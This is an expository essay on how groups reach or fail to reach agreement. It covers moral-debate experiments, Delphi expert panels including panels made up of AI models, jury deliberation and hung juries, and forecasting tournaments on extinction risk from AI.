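Members of like-minded groups share a lean that discussion can amplify. In *Reaching Consensus in Polarized Moral Debates*, Navajas, Álvarez Heduan and colleagues (2019) studied groups that often had no clear lean, made up of audience members at a TEDx event in Buenos Aires and a TED conference in Vancouver. They analyzed answers from 3,288 people in Buenos Aires and 582 in Vancouver.

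People rated how acceptable an action was, from 0 to 10, and how confident they felt. One scenario concerned an abortion after 20 weeks of pregnancy. In another, parents smothered their crying baby because soldiers would otherwise have found and killed the whole family. Depending on the scenario, 34 to 56% of people chose 0 or 10. They then formed groups of three with people sitting nearby and had up to two minutes per scenario to agree on a rating. They wrote an X if they failed, and there was no reward for agreeing. In Buenos Aires, each person then gave a revised rating alone.

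Navajas and colleagues compared two ways a group might reach agreement. If the majority prevails, a group that starts at 0, 9 and 10 should agree more easily than one at 0, 5 and 10, because two of its members are already close. If somebody mediates, the second group should do better, because the person at 5 can talk to both sides. The evidence favored mediation. Evenly spaced groups agreed more often, though the effect was small in Buenos Aires, and the person in the middle had the most influence on the joint rating. Agreement was also more common when that person was confident and the people at the extremes were less so. Navajas and colleagues call such confident moderates "confident grays". Most people near the middle were unsure, but about 29% of those who chose 5 rated their confidence 8 or higher.

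The revised ratings suggest that people influenced each other's private views and didn't just accept a compromise. In groups that had agreed, each extra point in one extreme member's first rating was associated with an extra third of a point in the other extreme member's final private rating. The figure was close to zero in groups that had failed to agree, and in imaginary groups that the researchers assembled from 98 students who had answered twice without discussion. However, people gave their final ratings right after the discussion, so the ratings can't show whether the change lasted.

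The average rating became more extreme in 41.1% of the debates and more moderate in 42.5%. The influence of the middle person helps explain how one process could produce both results. In the group at 0, 9 and 10, the average is 6.3 but the middle person is at 9, so agreeing near that person's view makes the group more extreme. The same person at 0 might be drawn towards 5 in one group and towards 9 in another, depending on who else is in the group. This is strong path dependence, even if each group agrees sincerely. The researchers also did not control which groups had confident moderates, so the groups that had them might have agreed without them.

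### What separates the two outcomes

Caluwaerts and colleagues (2023), in *Deliberation and polarization*, reviewed 80 studies published from 1966 to 2022. Of the 67 that found an effect, 29 found that discussion increased polarization and 31 that it reduced it. The differences between kinds of study are more useful than these totals, because the studies define polarization differently. Some count a group as polarized when its members converge on an extreme, others when its members split into opposing camps, and others measure how much people dislike the other side.

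| Kind of study | Number | Found more polarization | Found less |
|---|---|---|---|
| Like-minded groups | 11 | 64% | 27% |
| Mixed groups | 42 | 26% | 55% |
| With a facilitator | 46 | 24% | 52% |
| Without a facilitator | 25 | 56% | 16% |
| Face to face | 51 | 31% | 41% |
| Online | 14 | 43% | 36% |

Of the possible causes, group composition has the strongest support. The pattern in the review matches the experiments of Vinokur and Burnstein, and Grönlund and colleagues randomly assigned people to like-minded or mixed groups. Even in that study, the effect appeared mainly among opponents of immigration, since supporters hardly moved in mixed groups. The opponents in mixed groups also happened to start further from the middle than those in like-minded groups, so they had more room to move.

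The main evidence for moderation and rules comes from Strandberg and colleagues. The review's figures also support them, but partly reflect which discipline did the research. Political scientists tend to study mixed groups with a facilitator, and 59% of their studies found less polarization. Nearly 60% of studies by social psychologists, who tend to study short, unsupervised conversations, found more. Each discipline largely found what its theories predicted, so selective publication may have exaggerated the contrast. Caluwaerts and colleagues also warn that a facilitator might simply convey what the researchers hope to see.

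Balanced information should help if lopsided arguments are the main cause of polarization, but its effect is harder to judge. Of the 80 studies, 58 gave participants some information and only seven clearly gave none, which leaves little to compare. Grönlund and colleagues gave every discussion group the same briefing, so their experiment can't isolate the briefing's effect. A direct test would give half of a set of like-minded groups the other side's best arguments, with no moderator and no rules.

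The effect of having to reach a joint decision is the least certain. The Colorado groups tried to agree and became more extreme. In Buenos Aires, groups that agreed were more likely to become moderate than groups that did not. But those groups had chosen to agree, and the two experiments differed in almost every other way. A joint decision can also move a group in a direction that has little to do with its members' lean. Schkade, Sunstein and Kahneman (2000) found in *Deliberating About Dollars* that mock juries awarded more than their median member had favored beforehand.

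## Delphi panels: anonymous experts revising their estimates

People who talk a lot tend to sway a meeting, whether or not they know more than the others. In the 1950s, researchers at the RAND Corporation, an American military and policy research organization, developed a way to pool experts' opinions without holding a meeting. In their *Delphi method*, panelists do not know who gave which answer and influence one another only through written summaries. A typical exercise has six steps:

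1. The organizers send every panelist the same question and background information.
2. Panelists answer separately, usually with a number, and sometimes give reasons.
3. The organizers summarize the answers without names. The summary usually gives the median and the quartiles, which mark off the middle half of the answers.
4. Panelists read the summary and answer again.
5. The organizers repeat steps 3 and 4 for a fixed number of rounds, or until the answers agree closely enough or stop changing.
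6. The median of the final answers becomes the panel's answer.

In the version described in *Systematic Use of Expert Opinions* (Helmer-Hirschberg, 1967), organizers also invite anyone whose answer falls outside the middle half of answers to defend or reconsider it. Panelists don't have to agree. *The Delphi Method* (Dalkey, 1969) notes that opinions may still differ widely at the end, and that taking a median is meant to reduce the pressure to conform.

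### How many bombs?

Dalkey and Helmer (1963) reported the best-known early trial in *An Experimental Application of the DELPHI Method to the Use of Experts*. They asked seven experts how many 20-kiloton atomic bombs the Soviet Union would need to cut American munitions output to a quarter of its level at the time. Mukherjee (2017), in *Making a risky decision without data to guide you?*, lists the panel as four economists, a specialist in physical vulnerability, a systems analyst and an electronics engineer. The experts answered five times, a week apart.

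| | First round | Fifth round |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest estimate | 50 | 167 |
| Highest estimate | 5,000 | 360 |
| Highest ÷ lowest | 100 | 2.2 |
| Median | 200 | 276 |

The experts came to agree closely, but nobody knew the right number, and Mukherjee points out that they could have settled on a completely wrong one. A single panel also can't show whether the result is repeatable.

### Checking panels against known answers

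To test accuracy, Dalkey and his colleagues gave students questions whose answers the experimenters knew, such as how many telephones were in use in Africa in 1965. After the students saw the group's median and quartiles and answered again, the median improved on 89 questions, got worse on 51 and stayed the same on 80, so 64% of the changes were improvements.

Asking people to think again without showing them a summary did not have this effect. One group answered again a day later, and its median improved on nine questions and got worse on nine. A comparison group that saw a summary improved on eight and got worse on five. The difference is small for twenty questions, but a third group, which answered again after half an hour without a summary, improved on only four and got worse on seven.

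Later experiments mostly favor the method. Rowe and Wright (1999), in *The Delphi Technique as a Forecasting Tool*, found that Delphi panels were more accurate than a plain average of separate opinions in 12 studies and less accurate in two, with two ties. Compared with ordinary discussion groups, the panels were more accurate in five studies and less accurate in one, with two ties. These counts don't show how large the gains were. Rowe and Wright also found no consistent evidence that Delphi does better than other structured procedures, and they warn that laboratory versions differ from the original method in important ways.

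One difference is that many experiments use students and trivia. *Comparison of Group Judgment Techniques with Short-Range Predictions and Almanac Questions* (Dalkey and Brown, 1971) partly addresses this by showing that the method worked at least as well on short-range predictions as on trivia, but its panelists were also students and recent graduates.

The RAND students' average error was lowest when they had about 30 seconds per question, and higher when they had one or two minutes. Dalkey cautions that they had no new information to use and that harder questions may need longer, but he suspects that further thought stops helping sooner than people suppose.

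### Why the spread shrinks faster than the error

If every panelist moved to the group's median, all disagreement would disappear but the median's error would stay the same. For the group's answer to improve, the panelists who move must, on balance, have started further from the truth than those who stay. Dalkey found that students who kept their first answer, whom he called holdouts, tended to have been more accurate than those who changed theirs.

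In this invented example, the right answer is 100 and five people make the estimates below. Two keep their estimates, and the other three move theirs halfway to the group's mean.

| | First answers | Second answers |
|---|---|---|
| Holdouts | 90, 110 | 90, 110 |
| Those who move | 200, 300, 400 | 210, 260, 310 |
| Mean | 220 | 196 |
| Error of the mean | 120 | 96 |
| Standard deviation | 117 | 85 |

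The error falls by 20% but the spread falls by 27%, so the group now looks more reliable than it is. The person who started at 200 has moved away from the truth, because the mean was on the opposite side of 200 from the truth.

In Dalkey's data, questions with a narrower spread of first-round answers had smaller errors on average. By the second round the spread had shrunk by more than the error, and Dalkey concluded that the groups had converged too much. Close agreement is therefore a better sign of accuracy before people see one another's answers than afterwards.

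An answer's distance from the median best predicted whether a student would change it, and by how much. Its distance from the truth also mattered, but much less. The method therefore works when outliers are mostly wrong, but can do harm when a lone outlier is right. Confidence is not a dependable safeguard, because the students who rated themselves most competent were not more accurate as a group.

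### A false average

Panelists might move towards the median because they find it informative, or because they want to be near the group. One way to separate these motives is to show them a false median or mean. Scheibe, Skutsch and Schofer (1975), in *Experiments in Delphi Methodology*, did this with a class of 21 transportation planners, who rated the importance of nine goals for a new transport link in four rounds. After the first round, the researchers showed them a false group average for one goal, which was to keep construction and operating costs low.

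In the next round, some participants moved towards the false average, though they had seen no new facts or arguments. When they saw the real second-round ratings, most of the change disappeared, but the ratings stayed slightly lower than at the start. The real ratings were closer to participants' original views than the false ones had been, so following the group would also have brought them back, and the return doesn't show that they had recovered their independence. The experiment altered only one goal in one class, which is too little to show how strongly people are usually influenced by the group's ratings.

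Scheibe and colleagues found only sketchy evidence that less confident people changed their answers more. They also found that participants who stayed closest to the most common rating were the least satisfied with the exercise. They worried that some participants had capitulated "only on paper". Anonymity spares panelists from defending an unpopular view in front of colleagues, but it also makes it easy for them to write down a number they don't believe.

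Dalkey suggested three signs that a question of value might have something like a correct answer: individual judgments are not arbitrary, they converge after feedback, and similar groups reach similar judgments. The false average weakens the second sign, because people also moved towards a number that the researchers had made up. Similar judgments from separate groups would be better evidence, unless the groups shared a mistake. The group's influence does have limits. Dalkey mentions some evidence that people hardly converge when they are simply saying how they feel, and experts in a later tournament on extinction risk argued for months without agreeing.

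### Reasons as well as numbers

Organizers can also pass on panelists' reasons, which gives people something to judge besides the group's average. Dalkey tested this by asking students with outlying answers to explain them and showing the explanations to the whole panel. The panel's accuracy improved no more than that of a panel that saw only numbers. But the students had only their own vague knowledge to draw on, and Dalkey acknowledged that "hard information" might have helped.

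*Diverse Evidence, Better Forecasts* (2026) describes a panel of AI forecasters that exchange arguments but never see one another's numbers. In one example, three of them estimated the chance that Elon Musk would post at least 500 tweets in a given week. Two began at 12% and 8%, and the third at 62%, citing a study that found more than 100 interactions a day. The others pointed out that this figure included replies and retweets and came from an earlier period, and the third forecaster dropped to 18%. Musk did not reach 500, so the other two moved in the wrong direction when they rose to 18% and 31%, but the average still improved from 27% to 22%.

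None of the three could have copied a number, so at least this convergence came from the arguments. This is only one illustrative case, and it also shows that arguments can mislead people who were nearly right. Still, it suggests why the RAND result may not be general. Sharing reasons is more likely to help when one panelist knows something that exposes another's mistake.

### How the rules for stopping create agreement

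Medical researchers now often use Delphi panels to decide what a guideline should recommend. They usually report whether a panel reached "consensus", which depends on how they define it. *How Delphi studies in the health sciences find consensus* (2025) reviews 287 studies, of which 81% defined consensus as a certain percentage of panelists agreeing. The usual cut-offs were 70%, 75% and 80%, and studies differed on whether neighboring points on the rating scale counted as agreement. *Delphi Technique in Health Sciences* (2020) cites one review in which cut-offs ranged from 20% to 100%.

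Suppose twenty panelists rate a recommendation from 1 to 5. Eight choose 5, seven choose 4, three choose 3 and two choose 2. If both 4 and 5 count as agreement, 75% agree, which is consensus at a cut-off of 75% but not at 80%. If only 5 counts, 40% agree. If two of the five panelists who chose 2 or 3 then drop out, fifteen of the remaining eighteen rate it 4 or 5, which is 83%, so the panel passes the 80% cut-off even though nobody changed their rating.

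Some Delphi studies have lost more than 90% of their panelists, according to Speed and Metwally's *The Human-AI Hybrid Delphi Model* (2025). That figure doesn't show whether dissenters are more likely to leave, so it is unclear how much dropout affects agreement. When a study continues until people agree, frustrated panelists may also agree just to end the exercise, according to *Use of Delphi in health sciences research* (2023). More than 70% of Delphi studies avoid this by running for a fixed number of rounds.

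Even a sensible rule set in advance can favor agreement. *Assessing Intellectual Disability in Culturally and Linguistically Diverse Adults* (2026) counted a statement as agreed if at least 85% of panelists endorsed it, and sent statements with 70 to 85% to another round. A statement that narrowly missed therefore had a second chance to pass, perhaps through random changes in people's answers, while one that had passed by luck already counted as agreed. The paper did report the statements that still fell short as areas of disagreement.

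Scheibe and colleagues proposed stopping when the pattern of answers settles, even if people still disagree. They compare how many people chose each rating in successive rounds:

change = (sum of the differences in the number of people choosing each rating) ÷ (2 × number of panelists)

Dividing by 2 avoids counting each move twice, once at the rating a person leaves and once at the new one. For one goal, the differences added up to 12 after the second round, so with 21 panelists the change was 29%. After the third round, the differences added up to 4, a change of 10%. The researchers treated any change below 15% as stable.

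This rule can identify a panel that has split into two lasting camps, which would count as a failure if the goal were consensus. But if two panelists swap ratings, the measured change is zero. Organizers who stop at the first round with little change will also always report a stable result, even if the ratings held steady by chance or a new argument would have changed them again. And if panelists keep moving towards the average they have just seen, they will converge whether or not that average is right.

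A looser definition can produce consensus without any revision. Speed and Metwally report that panels of six experts on athletic training reached consensus on over 90% of items, but the panelists answered only once. Even when their ratings differed, an item could count as "conditional consensus" if their explanations showed that they had different circumstances in mind. This may reveal a real difference in assumptions, since two coaches may disagree about a training plan only because one is thinking of beginners. However, a single facilitator decided which disagreements to reclassify, so another facilitator might have reported a different figure.

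### Panels of AI models

In *Scalable Delphi*, Lorenz and Fritz (2026) ran the whole procedure with language models. Each panelist was a copy of the same model playing a different expert, such as a malware engineer or an intelligence analyst, and another model wrote the summaries. When the panels estimated how often AI agents succeed at cybersecurity tasks, the two strongest models' estimates correlated with the true rates at 0.91 to 0.98. But this test used a single round, so the accuracy is not evidence that revising estimates helps.

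Lorenz and Fritz did use feedback when they repeated a human study of ransomware with experts played by models. The average gap between the estimates of different experts played by the same model fell from 2.4 percentage points to 0.5, while the gap between estimates of the same expert played by two different models fell only from 4.8 points to 4.4. Because feedback reduced disagreement within each panel much more than disagreement between models, they recommend judging uncertainty by the first-round spread and by differences between models, not by how closely a panel agrees at the end.

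Human panels can differ by more. Lorenz and Fritz compared their models with two panels of human experts who had estimated how likely someone was to develop working malware with an AI system's help. Both panels gave higher estimates for more capable AI systems, but their estimates differed by 16.6 points on average. One model's panel was only 5 points from the first human panel, closer than the second human panel was. Because the two human panels differed this much, matching one of them is weak evidence of accuracy.

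The ransomware study also shows how a panel can agree on a misreading. According to the briefing, 30% of victims pay, and those who pay lose $550,000. The question was meant to be about the amount paid, but four of the five panelists in each AI panel multiplied the two figures and started from $165,000. Lorenz and Fritz found the mistake by reading the panelists' reasoning. When they reworded the question, one model's estimates came within 6% of the human median.

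## Juries: groups required to agree

A Delphi panel can finish with its members still divided, because the organizers only need a median. An American jury in a serious criminal trial must reach a unanimous verdict. If it can't, the jury is *hung* and the judge declares a mistrial. The prosecution may then drop the case, accept a guilty plea or try again before a new jury.

### How often juries fail to agree

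In *The American Jury* (1966), Harry Kalven and Hans Zeisel found that juries hung in 5.5% of 3,576 criminal trials from the 1950s. *Are Hung Juries A Problem?* (Hannaford-Agor, Hans and colleagues, 2002) found a similar average of 6.2% in 30 large counties between 1996 and 1998, but county rates ranged from 0.1% in Pierce County, Washington, to 14.8% in Los Angeles. In federal criminal trials, the rate stayed between 2.1% and 3.0% from 1980 to 1997.

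Some of this variation comes from how courts count. A jury may convict on two charges and deadlock on a third, and some courts call that a hung jury while others don't. Hannaford-Agor and colleagues studied four courts closely enough to count all three ways:

| Jury hung on | Los Angeles | Maricopa County (Phoenix) | Bronx | Washington, DC | All four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every charge | 11.7% | 3.3% | 3.1% | 12.8% | 7.5% |
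| The first charge, usually the most serious | 16.2% | 5.1% | 3.1% | 16.0% | 9.6% |
| At least one charge | 19.5% | 7.7% | 3.1% | 22.3% | 12.8% |

The courts in Los Angeles and Washington took part because they were worried about hung juries, so the combined figures for hung juries are probably higher than normal. Even so, about seven juries in eight agreed on every charge.

### Why they fail

The researchers then went through the 46 cases in which a jury hung on at least one charge, and identified a main reason in 43. The main reason was weak evidence in 27 cases, doubts about police testimony in seven, concerns about the fairness of the law in seven, and complexity in two. Bad deliberation, with a lot of conflict or a few domineering members, was never the main reason but contributed in 13 cases. The researchers call this analysis exploratory, and no second person checked the classifications.

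Jurors' own ratings also suggest that the evidence affects whether a jury hangs. No jury hung when its members thought the evidence clearly favored one side, but 24% of juries hung on at least one charge when their members thought it was most evenly balanced. On average, members of hung juries rated the prosecution's case about as strong as other jurors did, but they differed more from one another in their ratings.

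The National Center for State Courts, which ran the study, lists poor group dynamics among the three most important factors in its summary of the findings, along with ambiguous evidence and attitudes about fairness. The evidence for group dynamics is harder to interpret. The researchers' index of group dynamics includes how difficult the jury found it to reach a decision, and juries that never reached one are bound to score worse on that. Jurors also filled in the questionnaires after the trial, so those who had just failed to agree may have called one another unreasonable because of it.

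Nine counties reported what happened after 453 hung juries. About a third of the cases went to a new jury, and 69% of those retrials ended in conviction, 19% in acquittal and 8% in another hung jury. That 8% is barely above the average for first trials. If the evidence in a case made juries hang, second juries should often hang too, so the low rate suggests that deadlock depends a good deal on who happens to be on the jury. But prosecutors had already dropped or settled more than half of the 453 cases, probably including many of the weakest, and they could strengthen the others before trying them again.

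### The first ballot

Kalven and Zeisel noticed that a jury's verdict nearly always matched the majority on its first ballot. They compared deliberation to developing a photograph, which "brings out the picture, but the outcome is pre-determined". Juries in the four courts followed much the same pattern. When a substantial majority, such as eight of twelve jurors, favored conviction on the first ballot, 89% of juries convicted, and 87% acquitted when a similar majority favored acquittal.

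The size of the first majority also made a large difference to whether a jury hung. These rates come from the counts that Hannaford-Agor and colleagues report:

| Share of jurors in the first-ballot majority | Juries | Hung on at least one charge |
|---|---|---|
| 50–63% | 54 | 15% |
| 64–82% | 99 | 16% |
| 83% or more | 174 | 3% |

Deliberation can change votes even when the verdict matches the first-ballot majority. If a jury starts at nine to three for conviction and then convicts unanimously, three jurors have changed their votes. 24% of jurors said they had changed their minds during deliberation. The first ballot is an imperfect record of what jurors thought beforehand, because many juries talked for a while before voting. The majority and the verdict may also match because both reflect the same evidence.

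If juries always adopted the view of their first majority, their verdicts would be more repeatable than individuals' verdicts, even if nobody learned anything from the discussion. Suppose 70% of the public would convict on the evidence in a trial. Two people picked at random would give the same verdict 58% of the time (0.7² + 0.3²). A random group of twelve would have a majority for conviction 88% of the time and for acquittal 4% of the time, and would otherwise split evenly. Leaving out the even splits, two such juries would reach the same verdict 92% of the time. The gain disappears when the public is evenly divided, because two juries would then match half the time, as two individuals would.

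### Voting one way and believing another

*A Jury of One* (Waters and Hans, 2009) gives evidence on whether the jurors who changed their votes also changed their minds. It used questionnaires from 3,497 jurors in the same four courts, which asked what verdict each juror would have given if the decision had been theirs alone.

About 10% of jurors (351) disagreed with the verdict that their jury, or most of its members, favored. Of these, 269 went along with the others and 82 held out and hung the jury. At least one dissenter sat on 38% of juries. (The paper's abstract gives "over one-third" as a share of jurors, but the text shows it is a share of juries.) When Waters and Hans instead compared the private answers with the jury's final vote, the share of juries with a dissenter rose to 54%.

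Juries quite often return unanimous verdicts that some members, usually one or two, privately disagree with. But deliberation also seems to persuade people. In 43% of the juries that reached verdicts, more than a sixth of the members had started outside the majority, a larger share than still disagreed privately at the end.

Jurors who went along with the group against their own view were less certain of their first vote than other jurors and found it harder to decide on a verdict, so they were not mostly confident people who had been silenced. Over 40% of them said they had changed their minds during deliberation, compared with about a quarter of other jurors. They were also more likely to say they hadn't had enough time to express their views.

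Dissenters who favored acquittal held out much more often than those who favored conviction. Of the 167 who favored acquittal when most of their jury wanted to convict, 35% held out, compared with 12.5% of the 184 who favored conviction when most wanted to acquit. This may reflect the rule that a jury should convict only if the evidence leaves no reasonable doubt. A juror who believes the defendant is guilty, but sees that most of the others have doubts, has some reason to give way.

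The private answers are imperfect evidence of what jurors believed. Some jurors may have reported what they thought before deliberation, or what they would have preferred if the law were different, and 12% skipped the question. Hannaford-Agor and colleagues also suggest that some jurors see accepting a group decision as part of the job.

Whether a dissenter holds out depends partly on whether other jurors agreed with them at the start. In Kalven and Zeisel's study, 42% of hung juries ended with only one or two people in the minority, but those people had usually started with more allies. The same juror might therefore hang one jury and give in on another, depending on who the other jurors are.

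Judges sometimes add to the pressure by telling jurors in the minority to reconsider in light of the majority's view, though not simply to give in. This instruction, known as the *Allen charge*, goes back to an 1896 Supreme Court case. In the four courts, judges gave it to 20 juries that had reported trouble agreeing, and ten reached a verdict. Of the 16 such juries that received no help, eight reached a verdict. The instruction could still have had some effect, because the numbers are small and judges may have saved it for the hardest cases.

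### Unanimity or a majority

Reid Hastie, Steven Penrod and Nancy Pennington used mock juries to compare decision rules in *Inside the Jury* (1983). According to Hannaford-Agor and colleagues' review of the earlier research, juries that did not need unanimity deliberated for less time and often stopped as soon as they had enough votes. Their discussions were more often "verdict-driven": they began with a public vote, then sorted the evidence by which verdict it supported. Juries that had to be unanimous were more often "evidence-driven": they first tried to work out together what had happened, and voted later.

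Requiring unanimity gives the majority a reason to listen to the minority. If ten votes out of twelve are enough, a jury that starts at ten to two can finish without hearing from the other two. Later research cited in the same review found that under a unanimity rule, jurors in the minority had more opportunity to argue their case and were more satisfied with their part in the trial.

Verdict-driven mock juries also deadlocked more often. Hung juries in the four courts took their first vote somewhat earlier than the others, which is consistent with this. An early vote may make deadlock more likely, because people may find it harder to abandon a position they have announced. But the division could also cause the early vote, since a jury that can already tell it is divided may vote to see where everyone stands.

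In the four courts, 18 of the 43 hung juries with a recorded final vote had no more than two people in the minority. Allowing two dissenters would have produced verdicts in those 18 cases, or 42% of the 43, if deliberation had otherwise gone the same way. Kalven and Zeisel found that 5.6% of juries hung where the law required unanimity and 3.1% where it allowed majority verdicts, which is 45% lower. The two estimates are close, although places with different rules may differ in other ways.

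Fewer hung juries would not necessarily mean better verdicts. The economists William Neilson and Harold Winter argue that forcing a divided jury to convict or acquit raises the chance of a mistake, which must be weighed against the cost of a retrial. Oregon and Louisiana allowed majority verdicts in serious criminal trials until the Supreme Court ended the practice in 2020.

These mock juries don't establish how real juries behave. Hannaford-Agor and colleagues point out that experimenters often limit the time for discussion, and that nobody goes to prison. Someone who gives in during an experiment might hold out on a real jury to prevent what they see as a wrongful conviction.

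### Many juries, one case

Real courts almost never give the same case to two juries at once. A partial exception was the trial of Lyle and Erik Menendez for murdering their parents. Two juries heard the case, and neither reached a verdict. The Phoenix experiment from the opening section is much better evidence about whether different juries reach the same result, because many mock juries considered each injury case.

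Those juries tended to award more than their median member had favored, which Schkade and colleagues call a *severity shift*. They attribute it to a "rhetorical asymmetry," in which arguments for a larger award are more persuasive than arguments for a smaller one. It may be easier to argue that a large company won't notice a million dollars than to explain why half a million is enough.

Compromise could produce some of the same effect without anyone being persuaded. Suppose six jurors privately favor $0, $100,000, $300,000, $500,000, $1 million and $5 million. If they compromised by averaging these amounts, they would award $1.15 million, almost three times their median of $400,000, because the $5 million figure raises the mean so much.

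Either process makes the award depend heavily on chance. One juror who names a very high figure or argues well for a large award can raise the result by millions, but no juror can lower it below zero. Schkade and colleagues conclude that deliberation made erratic dollar awards even more erratic, which fits the wide spread of the Phoenix awards.

Deliberation had a different effect when juries rated the deserved punishment on a scale. High ratings went up and low ratings went down, as group polarization would predict. This moved serious and minor cases further apart, so it needn't make verdicts less repeatable. Separate juries will still agree if they all shift each case in the same direction.

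Jurors have trouble setting dollar awards even before they deliberate. In an earlier experiment, reported in *Assessing Punitive Damages (with Notes on Cognition and Valuation in Law)*, Sunstein, Kahneman and Schkade (1998) tried to separate the tasks jurors do well from those they can do only with great inconsistency. Judging how outrageous the conduct was is a task jurors do well. A dollar scale, however, has no upper limit and gives them little idea of what counts as a severe award, and they don't get a better idea from half an hour of discussion with five other people who have the same problem.

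These results come from mock juries of six, with a short time limit and no real money at stake. Longer discussion might have given jurors time to notice and question an arbitrary figure, but it would also have given them more time to talk each other into higher awards.

### What the judge would have decided

Kalven and Zeisel found another way to get two answers to the same case. They asked the judge in each trial what verdict he or she would have given without a jury. Hannaford-Agor and colleagues repeated the comparison in the four courts. Leaving out hung juries and evenly mixed verdicts, the results were:

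| | Kalven and Zeisel | Four courts, 2000–2001 |
|---|---|---|
| Judge and jury both for conviction | 2,217 | 133 |
| Judge and jury both for acquittal | 479 | 42 |
| Judge for conviction, jury for acquittal | 603 | 65 |
| Judge for acquittal, jury for conviction | 77 | 9 |
| Agreement | 80% | 70% |
| Agreement expected by chance | 62% | 54% |

The last row shows how often judges and juries would have matched if each had convicted at the same overall rate but ignored the facts of the case. Most defendants who go to trial are convicted, so judges and juries would often match by chance. Agreement of 70% is therefore less impressive than it sounds, though clearly better than chance.

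In both studies, almost nine in ten disagreements were cases in which the jury acquitted and the judge would have convicted. This pattern would arise if juries saw the evidence the same way as judges but demanded stronger proof. In the four courts, however, jurors, judges and the opposing lawyers saw the evidence somewhat differently, and their ratings of which side it favored correlated at only 0.36 to 0.44.

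Kalven and Zeisel attributed 52% of the disagreements between judge and jury to the evidence, 30% to jurors' feelings about the law, and 11% to their feelings about the defendant. The two may therefore agree about what a defendant did and still disagree about whether to convict.

The comparisons also don't show who was right, because neither study had an independent record of whether the defendants were guilty. Even when judge and jury agreed, a sincere eyewitness who identified the wrong person could have misled both.

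## Forecasters and experts arguing about extinction risk

Unlike courts, which rarely find out whether a jury was right, forecasters usually learn eventually whether they were right, so an organizer can reward them for accuracy as well as for persuading others. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute, an American research group, rewarded both in a tournament about threats to humanity. Its researchers expected months of argument to bring people's estimates together.

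### The tournament

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament ran from June to October 2022 and had 169 participants. Of these, 89 were superforecasters, people with a record of accurate forecasts in earlier tournaments. The other 80 were experts on subjects such as AI, nuclear war and biological threats. The 172 questions ranged from the cost of hydrogen in 2024 to the chance of human extinction by 2100.

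Participants first made forecasts alone, then revised them over three more stages. They worked in teams, which wrote up their main arguments, and finally argued with other teams. The organizers offered prizes for written reasons that would improve other people's forecasts.

Rewarding accuracy is harder when the outcome won't be known until 2100. Hadshar's summary of the AI results, written with the Institute, describes the solution, called *reciprocal scoring*. On questions about the years after 2030, participants gave their own estimates and predicted those of the other experts and superforecasters. Those who predicted the others' estimates best got the highest scores.

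The final median estimates of the risk from AI were:

| Outcome | Group | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI kills more than 10% of humans within five years | AI experts | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |
| | Superforecasters | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
| AI causes extinction or leaves fewer than 5,000 people | AI experts | 0.02% | 1.1% | 3% |
| | Superforecasters | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 0.38% |

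About 30 AI experts answered these questions, and they thought extinction by 2100 was eight times as likely as the superforecasters did. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* reports that few people changed their minds, even among the most active participants. Morris, who reviewed the tournament with the Institute, reports that on the questions where people disagreed most at the start, they disagreed nearly as much at the end.

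The two groups disagreed about other dangers as well as AI. The gap in percentage points was largest for AI, but a commenter on the announcement pointed out that nuclear experts put the risk of extinction from nuclear war at 0.55%, about seven times the superforecasters' 0.074%. People who gave high estimates for one danger also tended to give high estimates for the others. A general difference in how people judge unlikely disasters would produce this pattern, and arguments about AI alone would not remove that difference.

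The groups' estimates differed by a factor of eight, but they agreed much more about what to do. When the organizers asked how to divide an extra $10,000, or the time of 100 new researchers, both groups gave AI the largest share.

### Why the result was puzzling

Suppose a superforecaster who puts extinction from AI at 0.38% meets an expert who puts it at 3%. In odds, these are about 1 to 262 and 1 to 32. To move from the first to the second, the superforecaster needs evidence about eight times as likely to turn up if AI is going to cause extinction as if it isn't. The expert's arguments might supply some of it. An informed person's belief in 3% is also some evidence, and the superforecaster's estimate gives the expert a reason to come down. People who update this way should normally close at least part of the gap, although theorems that predict full agreement assume that everyone starts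 from the same assumptions.

Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, say that the stalemate would be puzzling if participants had been weighing evidence methodically, but less so if they were looking for support for what they already believed and risked less embarrassment the further away the answer was. In support, they report that people who were very worried about AI made especially extreme forecasts about the distant future but not about the next few years. These people also overestimated how worried others were.

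That evidence could also reflect a belief that AI will become dangerous only after it far surpasses humans, since someone who believes this should also give ordinary forecasts for 2024 and alarming ones for 2100. And we can't infer much from the pattern about the superforecasters, who did not move much either.

Some participants blamed the format. In the comments on the announcement, one recalled spending about 90 minutes on a single forecast, often waiting more than a week for feedback, and knowing teammates only as a dozen mostly anonymous usernames. Another had wanted to set up calls because comment threads seemed inadequate for such complicated topics. A third suspected that strong team identities had made people stubborn. These complaints suggested a follow-up in which fewer people would spend more time talking directly to one another.

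### Eleven sceptics and eleven concerned participants

The Institute ran that follow-up in April and May 2023. It was an *adversarial collaboration*, a research format in which opponents work together to find out what would settle their dispute. Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues recruited 11 sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, and 11 people concerned about AI (*Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*). The concerned group consisted of AI safety researchers and other researchers who knew the subject well.

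The main question was whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, meaning extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years. Over eight weeks, participants debated in an online forum and in one-to-one video calls with someone from the other side. On the calls, each person had to summarize the other's view before the pair looked for questions that might change their minds. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31. The sceptics also read a series of essays on AI risk and questioned outside specialists.

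By the end of the discussion, the sceptics' median estimate had risen from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the concerned group's had fallen from 25% to 20%. Six concerned participants lowered their estimates and none raised them, but three of the six said they did so because governments and the public had begun to take AI seriously after the release of GPT-4 that spring. The study had no control group of concerned people who followed the news for two months without debating anyone. The five-point fall is therefore poor evidence that the discussion persuaded people.

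The two sides seem to have understood each other's arguments. At the end, the researchers asked everyone for the three best arguments on each side. The sceptics' list for their own side included the difficulty of killing everyone, the number of things that would have to go wrong, and the lack of real examples. The concerned participants gave much the same list on the sceptics' behalf. The sceptics also correctly reported the other side's main points, such as that nobody knows how to make advanced AI reliably share human aims and that competition encourages developers to be careless.

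Rosenberg and colleagues describe their findings in one part of the report as moderate evidence that misunderstanding and lack of engagement don't explain the disagreement, and in another part as strong evidence. "Moderate" seems more accurate, because a person can state an argument correctly without seeing why others find it convincing. Still, it is hard to believe that sceptics who spent 80 hours on the subject had never encountered the case for concern.

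### Questions that might change minds

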